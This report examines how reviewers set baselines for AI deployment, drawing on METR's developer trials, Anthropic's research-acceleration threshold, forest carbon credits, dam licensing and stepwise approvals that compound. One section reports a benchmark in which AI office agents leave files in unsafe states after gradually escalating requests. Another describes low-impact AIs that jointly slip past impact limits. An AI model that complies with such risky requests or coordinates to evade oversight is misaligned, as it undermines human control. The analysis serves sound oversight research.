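METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Fortune describes the participants as experienced software engineers who expected AI to speed up their work. The sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to the blogger Dubach, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

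That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR started a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it announced that the new data were unreliable and that it was changing the design (METR, 2026). The main reason was that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. In addition, developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long a task took.

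METR believes that these refusals make its estimate of the speed-up too low. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 20, or by 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks to avoid doing them by hand, the study would measure no effect. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

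Tasks in the second study took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but the range for each estimate extends to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks these figures are probably a lower bound on the true benefit to these developers.

A bias in the other direction may grow with time. A developer who has used AI every day for years will have lost practice at working without it. Their days without AI then show the effect of taking AI away, which makes it look more useful than it would in comparison with a developer who never had it. METR doesn't report this effect, but one developer compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

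METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join.

### Anthropic's test for doubled research speed

Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, relies on a comparison of this kind for a safety decision. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the definition of dramatic acceleration as a doubling over "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic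 looks for a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes two ways of judging this. The first is a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic fits a straight line to the scores of its leading models before Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and checks whether later models score above the line. The second is a set of internal measures of productivity and AI use, which Anthropic publishes only in part for competitive reasons. Anthropic used the same method in September for Claude Mythos 5.1. That model was above the line by about as much as other recent models, and Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed.

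The line records past progress, so it isn't an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. AI had already helped with the later models on it. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic's staff produced 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021 to 2024. The line also reflects growth in computing power, which can speed up research even if AI does none of it.

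The doubling could be relative to the past rate or to the rate the company would have today without AI. Suppose progress is now 1.2 times as fast as it used to be. If it would have stayed at its old rate without AI, the acceleration is 1.2 by either measure. But if research has become harder and progress without AI would have dropped to half its old rate, AI is making progress 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The index would look the same in both cases. Anthropic writes that its use of AI has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", which implies that the rate without AI would be lower. Calculating the acceleration relative to that rate requires knowing how much lower it would be, and the public part of the system card doesn't include that figure.

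The other published evidence is inconclusive. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, so it's unlikely that any large team there still works without AI and could serve as a control group. But that percentage doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up work. If engineers who used to write 100 lines a day now write 20 and leave 80 to Claude, Claude's share is 80% but total output hasn't changed.

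Output has risen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The developers METR studied in 2025 made the same kind of estimate, and thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In its comments on Mythos 5.1, METR suspects that the staff estimates for Mythos Preview were also too high.

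Kwa tries to infer the gain from the code itself. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, code output rises by a factor $M$ and nothing else speeds up, a standard economic model gives

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

for the increase in a researcher's total output. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $U$ is 2.83. Because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that is barely useful, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Progress also depends on computing power, so he converts $U$ into overall research speed by raising it to the power 0.55, a rule he takes from Ryan Greenblatt. That turns 2.83 into 1.77, below the threshold. But the value of 0.5 for $\beta$ is roughly the median of what people told Kwa was reasonable. With 0.3 the same calculation gives 1.4, and with 0.7 it gives 2.2, which is above the threshold.

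The conversion from staff productivity to AI progress is just as uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that AI makes the staff four times as productive, but estimates that a gain that large would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Kwa's rule gives 2.1 times for the same gain.

Anthropic also has to decide which gains to attribute to AI. Mythos Preview scored well above the line. According to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. The researchers presumably know who had each idea, but it is harder for them to know how long the experiments would have taken without AI-written code.

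METR, an outside organization, has checked some of this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it unpublished material for the February 2026 risk report, including some results of Anthropic's monitoring for acceleration. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers. But when METR assessed Mythos 5.1, it considered Anthropic's method of calculating the acceleration outside the scope of its review. The public therefore has Anthropic's conclusion and some of the inputs, but can't reproduce the estimate. Anthropic also warns that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration.

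One test Anthropic uses doesn't require anyone to work without AI today. A model is given the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and asked to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The engineers' answer is already recorded, so it won't get worse as people lose practice. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it can't replace them. But the test provides little evidence of how fast research would go without AI.

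### Forest carbon credits

In forest conservation, money can depend on a forecast of a world that never existed. Developers of forest projects sell carbon credits for deforestation they expect their projects to prevent. They forecast how much forest would disappear without the project, often from past losses in a reference area, and earn credits when the actual loss is smaller.

Thales West and colleagues tested such forecasts in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023). They compared 26 projects in six countries with synthetic controls built from similar areas without projects, and found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public information to compare credits, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported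 5.4 million, about 6% of that.

Edward Mitchard and colleagues disputed this in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023). They argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable data and poorly matched control areas, and had made calculation errors that biased the results against the projects. An earlier study by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared 40 projects with matched patches of forest and found 47% less deforestation in the project areas over the first five years.

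Projects can reduce deforestation and still earn far too many credits. Suppose a developer forecasts the loss of 100 hectares, when only 20 would have been lost without the project, and the project reduces the actual loss by 47%, to 10.6 hectares. The developer gets credit for saving 89.4 hectares but has saved only 9.4. So the exact 6% may be wrong, but the dispute over it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

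Setting a baseline in advance doesn't make it accurate, and the sellers of these credits had a reason to forecast heavy forest loss. A water vendor paid for each outage its AI prevents would have the same reason to predict many outages without it. In 2023 Verra, which runs the largest registry of such credits, adopted a method in which it supplies regional deforestation data instead of letting developers choose a reference area. A city could similarly have someone other than the vendor write the forecast.

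West and colleagues could check the forecasts only because comparable forest without projects still existed. Even there, spillovers are possible, since loggers kept out of one forest may move to the next and make the project look better than it is. If every city automates its water network, a later researcher will have no unautomated cities to build a synthetic control from.

### Keeping some places free of AI

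A government could prevent that by deliberately leaving some districts or teams without the AI. Comparing them with the rest would show what access to the AI does, including slow effects, such as lost skills, that an eight-week trial would miss. Their staff would also stay in practice and could help if the AI failed elsewhere, which may matter more to the city than the measurement.

People who do without AI, like any control group, would not show what the world would be like without it. If Anthropic took AI away from a few research teams, those teams would still use software and research results that other teams had produced with it. Comparing them with the other teams would leave out part of what AI contributes to the company.

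The number of districts that must go without automation depends on how soon the reviewers want an answer. Suppose the invented water network has 20 districts, each with its own staff pool starting at about 100, and that pools differ between districts by a standard deviation of 10 for unrelated reasons. With two districts left out of the automation, the average gap has to reach about 15 points to stand out from chance, which happens at the 12th change. With ten left out, about 9 points are enough, and the gap reaches that at the seventh. Detecting the gap five changes earlier would mean leaving half the city without automation instead of a tenth.

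Whether it is fair to leave some districts without the AI depends on what the AI does for people. Doctors generally accept a randomised trial only while they don't know which treatment is better. If the automated districts soon have fewer outages and less illness, leaving the others as they are becomes hard to justify, even though the loss of skills that the reviewers want to measure may take another ten years to matter. Drawing lots gives every district the same chance of being left out, but the residents of those left out then go without the benefits year after year.

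The usual remedies weaken the comparison. The city could introduce the AI to all districts in random order, but the comparison would end once the last district had it. It could compensate volunteers for going without the AI, but as METR found with its developers, the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up. Having each district give up the AI for a year in turn seems fairest, but a district that has relied on it for several years has lost staff and practice, so that year would measure the effects of withdrawing the AI rather than of never having adopted it.

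Paying volunteers seems the best of these options for a water network, provided the city can still protect their health and lets them leave. The city would need to recruit them before the first change. If it has already automated every district, its only option is to retrain its staff and then switch one district back.

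## Whether small approved changes add up unnoticed

In the water example, the reviewers applied their per-step test correctly to all forty changes, and every change passed. The staff pool still ended up 45.5% smaller than if nobody had deployed the AI.

If each change leaves the pool smaller than its baseline by a share $d$, then $n$ changes leave

$$(1-d)^n$$

of what there would otherwise have been. Compared with doing nothing at each step, $d$ is about 1.5%. Suppose the reviewers also set a limit of 20% on the total loss. The 15th change breaks it, because only 79.6% of the never-deployed pool then remains. Against the starting state, retirements count as well, so $d$ is 2% and the 12th change breaks the limit. The per-step test never objects. It would show the same gap of 1.5% at the 400th change, when almost nobody would be left.

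Adding the gaps gives 60% after forty changes, which overstates the total because each change takes 1.5% of what the earlier changes left. The error is small early on, when the sum passes 20% at the 14th change instead of the 15th.

The reviewers could instead tighten the test for each step. To keep the total loss within a limit $L$ over $n$ changes, they would allow each change at most

$$d = 1-(1-L)^{1/n},$$

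or 0.56% for a limit of 20% over forty changes. But they would need to know in advance how many changes were coming, and at 0.56% they would have refused every one of the forty. A per-step test also limits the size of a proposal more than its effect on the city. A vendor whose plan would cost 10% of the pool could split it into seven parts that cost about 1.5% each, and all seven would pass the original test. Nobody has to intend this, because selecting planners by their record of approvals favours those that happen to propose small pieces.

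### Effects that do not build up

Suppose reviewers approve one change per step, and each change causes ten extra outages at first, then half as many at each later step as people get used to it. However long this continues, there will never be more than 20 extra outages in a step. If the number fell by only 5% per step, there would be 174 extra outages at step 40. In general, if each change adds an effect $e$ and a share $f$ of the accumulated effect disappears at every step, the total levels off at $e/f$. A per-step test is therefore fairly safe when recovery is fast compared with the pace of approvals.

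Effects can also cancel out. If each change randomly raised or lowered the cost of running the network by 1.5%, forty changes would typically move it by about 9%. And the city can reverse some changes completely, for example by going back to its old chlorine supplier.

Lost skills don't recover by themselves, and each of the forty changes adds to the loss because they all replace the same kind of work. A running total is worth keeping for effects like these, but keeping one for every variable would give reviewers too many figures, most of which return to normal.

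### Several AIs, each with a small effect

Some effects are much larger in combination than their sum. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use this to get useful work from AIs that they otherwise want to restrain. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. An AI called Alice calculates the laser's x-coordinate, and another called Bob calculates the y-coordinate. Each AI counts its impact only in worlds where the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so supplying the right coordinate has very little impact. Both AIs therefore supply it, and the laser hits the asteroid.

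The same thing could happen by accident with a series of low-impact AIs. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the other AIs exist and to what they produce. They call this a patch for one problem, and point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

The patch might stop one AI from counting on another to complete a harmful plan, but it doesn't limit their combined impact. Alice and Bob are already indifferent in much this way, which is why their joint impact is so large. If forty AIs each automated one station and ignored the other 39, each would measure a loss of about 1.5%. The indifference may also fail when AIs work in the same place. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other working, but each had to act as if the other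 were off, their behaviour would probably become undefined.

All this concerns an agent's objective, but a reviewer who receives all forty plans can add up their effects whatever the AIs' objectives are. If the plans go to different reviewers, the effects can again add up unnoticed. One board might approve the automation, another a cut in the technical college's budget, and a third the closure of a depot that stocks manual valves. Each board would see a small effect on the ability to run the network by hand, and no one would be responsible for the total.

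### Agents in a workspace that keeps its history

An approval pipeline also depends on AI components that may not object to gradual change. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office agents in a workspace that persists from one request to the next. The benchmark contains 157 chains of requests, in which risky requests can follow ordinary work. An agent failed if it left a file in a state the researchers had defined beforehand as unsafe. The overall failure rate was 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the nine models, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%.

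This is only indirect evidence about accumulation, because the risk in the benchmark comes from an identifiable request, whereas none of the forty water changes is dangerous by itself. The overall rate also doesn't show how much the gradual approach contributed, since some agents might have done the same thing if asked at the outset. The setting is deliberately minimal, with agents that can only list, read and write files. The models at both ends of the range are small and cheap. The result also depends on the surrounding software. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 through a different set of tools, its failure rate was only 3.8%, but it also did less of the harmless work.

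The way they scored the agents is useful to a reviewer. They judged the files rather than what the agent said about them, which was possible because they had decided in advance which results were unacceptable. A water board that had written down the limit "no more than 20% below the pool we would otherwise have had" could check the fortieth change the same way.

### Renewing the licence of an old dam

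In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric dams for decades at a time. When a licence expires, FERC needs a baseline to compare renewal against, but by then the river as it was before the dam no longer exists.

In *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered two hydroelectric plants on Oregon's McKenzie River, one operating since 1911 and the other since 1930. When the commission renewed their licence for 40 years, it used the existing river, with the plants running, as its baseline. Conservation groups and the state's fish and wildlife department wanted a comparison with the river as it would be today if the plants had never been built, which this report calls the never-deployed baseline.

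The court sided with FERC. The licensing statute doesn't mention baselines, so under the law of the time the court only had to decide whether FERC's choice was reasonable. It found that fifty years of development had changed the valley's land use, water flows and fish species, and that making anyone reconstruct the old environment "defies common sense and notions of pragmatism". It thought even a successful reconstruction would at best describe the cumulative effect of those changes.

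Reviewers who worry about accumulation want that description. The court gave stronger reasons against trying to restore the old river than against measuring what has happened to it. It added that nothing in the statute makes recreating the past the only acceptable future for the river, which is essentially the objection to offsetting. FERC could still consider past damage when it set conditions. The new licence would raise the minimum flow to 1,000 cubic feet per second in the stretches that the plants bypass, and require better passages for fish.

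The two sides were also partly arguing about different baselines. The groups asked what the river would be like now without the plants, while FERC replied that it would learn little from trying to work out what the river had been like before a 50-year-old project. Good records from before construction would have met FERC's objection, but they wouldn't have answered the groups' question, because farms and towns would have changed the river even without the plants.

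The court then had to decide what "no action" meant. The groups said it meant issuing no licence. FERC argued that if it did nothing, the plants would by law keep running on the old terms, whereas denying a licence would require further action, such as removing the dams. The Ninth Circuit agreed with FERC. The water reviewers faced the same choice at step 27, between a city where the AI stops and one where the existing controllers keep running without the new plan. FERC's definition fits what happens after a refusal. But FERC also said that in most cases nobody would consider denying the licence and removing the dams a reasonable alternative, partly because dams provide flood control and irrigation. So the river's users had come to depend on the dams long before anyone reviewed the whole arrangement.

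Nineteen years later, the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled a licence because FERC had left out past damage. The D.C. Circuit's *American Rivers v. FERC* (2018) concerned seven hydroelectric developments on the Coosa River, mostly in Alabama, the oldest dating from the 1920s. In 2013, FERC had given the Alabama Power Company a new 30-year licence after finding that it would have no significant environmental impact. FERC relied partly on an opinion from the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which accepted that the dams had probably helped to wipe out several species but maintained that it could consider only current and future operations.

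In the same opinion, the Service predicted that operations could harm or kill up to 100% of several protected mussels and snails at particular sites, yet it concluded that no species was in jeopardy. The government's lawyers argued that the animals had lived in degraded conditions since at least 1964 and that the new licence would improve those conditions. The court rejected this argument because the endangered-species rules defined the baseline to include the past and present effects of human activity, and the Service's handbook required it to judge those effects together with the new ones. The Service had treated the harm from the dams' continued operation as part of the baseline, then left the baseline out when it added up the effects.

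The D.C. Circuit found the same fault in FERC's wider environmental review. Regulations required agencies to consider actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant" and barred them from splitting a large action into small pieces. FERC had also dismissed the death of as many as 1.3 million fish a year in the turbines, partly because many young fish die anyway. The court answered that fish that survive those early dangers must now also survive the turbines, so the death rates compound.

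The 2018 opinion may conflict with the D.C. Circuit's 2000 ruling on a licence renewal on the Penobscot River. In that case, FERC used the terms of the old licence as "no action", and the court accepted existing conditions as the baseline, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Conservation Law Found. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DC Circuit Sinks FERC Hydro License* (2018), a law firm's commentary, notes the possible conflict and says a later court might reconcile the cases by accepting existing conditions under the licensing statute but not under the environmental ones.

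They can also be reconciled by using each for a different purpose. Existing conditions are a sensible standard for comparing the options FERC has now, and past damage matters for judging whether the total damage is too great. Water reviewers could likewise compare each plan with the network as it runs today and measure the total loss from a fixed starting point.

The law has changed a good deal since both rulings. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the kind of deference to agencies that the 1999 decision relied on, although it left earlier decisions based on that deference in place. In 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its environmental-review regulations, including those on cumulative effects. That year the Supreme Court also told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to give agencies wide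 latitude over what an environmental review covers. A challenge like the one over the Coosa would therefore probably be harder to win in 2026, at least the part about the general review. FERC's latest changes don't settle the matter because they don't concern renewals. Its two orders of July 16 shorten reviews for some terminated licences and recreation projects, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Streamlines Reviews to Expedite Actions at Hydropower Projects* (2026).

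The Coosa dams kept running after the court cancelled their licence. Two months later, FERC's *Alabama Power Company; Notice of Reinstatement of Authorization for Continued Project Operation* (2018) restored the company's permission to operate them. FERC's *Notice of Availability of the Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement* (2023) announced that a fuller environmental review was complete, more than 18 years after the company applied for the new licence.

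### When the people who remember leave

In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists in each generation take the fish stocks when they began their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Species can then disappear gradually without anyone recording a large loss, and recovery targets are set too low.

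Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes as evidence. One of his examples is a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got caught in his mackerel nets. Such accounts don't give population numbers, but they show that an animal was once common enough to be a nuisance.

To look for the effect, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations for *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, even though the generations lived in the same communities and could have asked each other.

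A review board can have this problem while following its rules exactly. Suppose each member of the water board serves for ten steps and compares the staff pool with its size when they joined. Four successive members would each see a fall of 18.3%, which is within a limit of 20%, but over their four terms the pool would fall by 55.4%. The same happens if the board keeps its members but resets its baseline every ten steps. Risk creep in developers' safety frameworks has a similar cause when each new model is added to the baseline for the next.

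### Keeping a running total

The most direct remedy is to keep the per-step test and add a running total. Reviewers then check both how much loss a change would cause and how much of the overall allowance remains. They would refuse the 15th water change, or ask the planner to add enough training to make up the loss. This requires a starting point that nobody can reset, a quantity measured the same way throughout, and a record of every change that affects that quantity, including changes that other boards approve.

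The total will be wrong if reviewers leave out small effects. If they record every effect under 2% as zero because it is "no significant effect", their total after forty such changes will be zero.

A less obvious error comes from using the stepwise baseline to calculate the entries. Suppose that after the 20th change the technical college closes its water course because the utility hires so few people. Retirement without replacement then takes 1% of the pool per step instead of 0.5%. The gap at each step is still 1.5%, because the higher rate applies whether or not the reviewers approve the next change. After forty changes, compounding these gaps gives a loss of 45.5%. But the pool has fallen to 40.3, compared with 81.8 in the never-deployed world, where the course stayed open, so the loss relative to that world is 50.8%. Compounding the stepwise gaps therefore gives the never-deployed comparison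 only if earlier approvals don't change background conditions. After long deployment they probably do, so the reviewers should also count the pool itself periodically.

A limit on the total change favours whoever applies first. Once the first fourteen changes have used up nearly all of the allowance, little is left for the 15th, even if it would prevent more illness than the others combined. The reviewers could allow more changes if planners restore skills through training, provided somebody checks that the training works before the next approval.

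### Recording a forecast at deployment

Reviewers need to estimate what the pool would have been if the AI had never been deployed, so that they don't count ordinary retirement in the running total. This estimate is easiest to make before the first change. If a forecast were on file from the first year, later reviewers would avoid much of the reconstruction that the Ninth Circuit thought unreasonable.

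The forecasters should record their assumptions as well as their figures, such as how many apprentices the utility would have hired and what would have happened if a neighbouring town had competed for them. Later reviewers can then update the forecast with what actually happened. As with forest carbon credits, the seller shouldn't write the forecast.

Uncertainty about the retirement rate starts to matter at the 12th change. With the earlier range of 0% to 1% per step, that change breaks the 20% limit if the true rate is 0%, but the limit holds until the 22nd change if the rate is 1%. The reviewers therefore have to decide in advance which end of the range to use. If they choose the cautious end, they assume that nobody would have retired, and their test is the same as a comparison with the starting state.

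A board can reasonably revise the forecast when an assumption turns out to be wrong. But if it keeps lowering the forecast as the pool shrinks, it will repeat the pattern Pauly described in fisheries. It should publish the original forecast beside every revision and explain the difference.

### Reviewing the whole arrangement

In a periodic review, reviewers consider whether the city would accept the whole arrangement if it were deciding now. They can look at combinations that were not considered in any single approval, such as automated stations and a closed college course. The reviewers need a timetable, access to the original records and the power to change earlier approvals. It also helps if some reviewers had no part in those approvals.

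How often reviewers meet affects how much damage builds up before they find a breach. If they meet every ten steps, they don't notice the breach at the 15th change until step 20, when the loss is 26.2%. Meeting every five steps, they would find it immediately, at a loss of 20.4%.

Dam licensing shows how such a review can fail even when the law requires it. The reviews come decades apart, so people have had time to build their lives around the dam. If the reviewers use existing conditions as their only baseline, the review is another per-step test with a very long step. If operation continues automatically during the review, the operator loses little from delay. In that situation the review can still produce better conditions, as it did on the McKenzie River, but refusing the license is hardly a real option.

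Events may also require an early review, so the reviewers need a trigger for one. The D.C. Circuit found the trigger for the Coosa dams inadequate. The Fish and Wildlife Service was to reopen its assessment if the harm to protected animals exceeded its prediction, but for several species it had predicted that up to 100% could be harmed. Government lawyers also admitted in court that for some species nobody could detect the harm. For the water network, "review everything if the pool falls below 75" would work better, because the utility can count the pool and the pool can reach that level, as it would at the 15th change.

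### Staying able to run the network by hand

The city can also stay able to run the network without the AI throughout. This keeps withdrawal safe, so the reviewers never have to approve a plan merely because stopping would be worse. It requires staff, spare parts and regular drills in which people operate the network themselves. Keeping the pool at 60 despite ordinary retirement would take 0.3 people's worth of new skill per step. If automation kept reducing the pool by 2% per step, it would take 1.2.

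This rule is the easiest of the four to test directly, because a drill doesn't require an estimate of any other world. But the rule doesn't measure the total. After the 25th change the pool is 60.3, which is enough to run the network but already 31.6% below the never-deployed figure.

The number of people needed can also rise. Suppose each change makes the network 1% harder to run by hand, because the new stations have fewer manual controls. The pool then becomes too small at the 17th change instead of the 26th. A board that still checked for 60 people would keep believing the city was safe for nine changes after it no longer was.

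A realistic drill would reveal this, but holding one on a hot weekday may leave some people without water. The utility would learn little about handling a burst main on such a day from a drill held on a mild Sunday with two weeks' notice. The fallback also looks more wasteful each year the AI works well, so the council may cut the fallback's budget slightly every year, and each cut will seem harmless compared with the year before. The reviewers would need a running total of those cuts as well.
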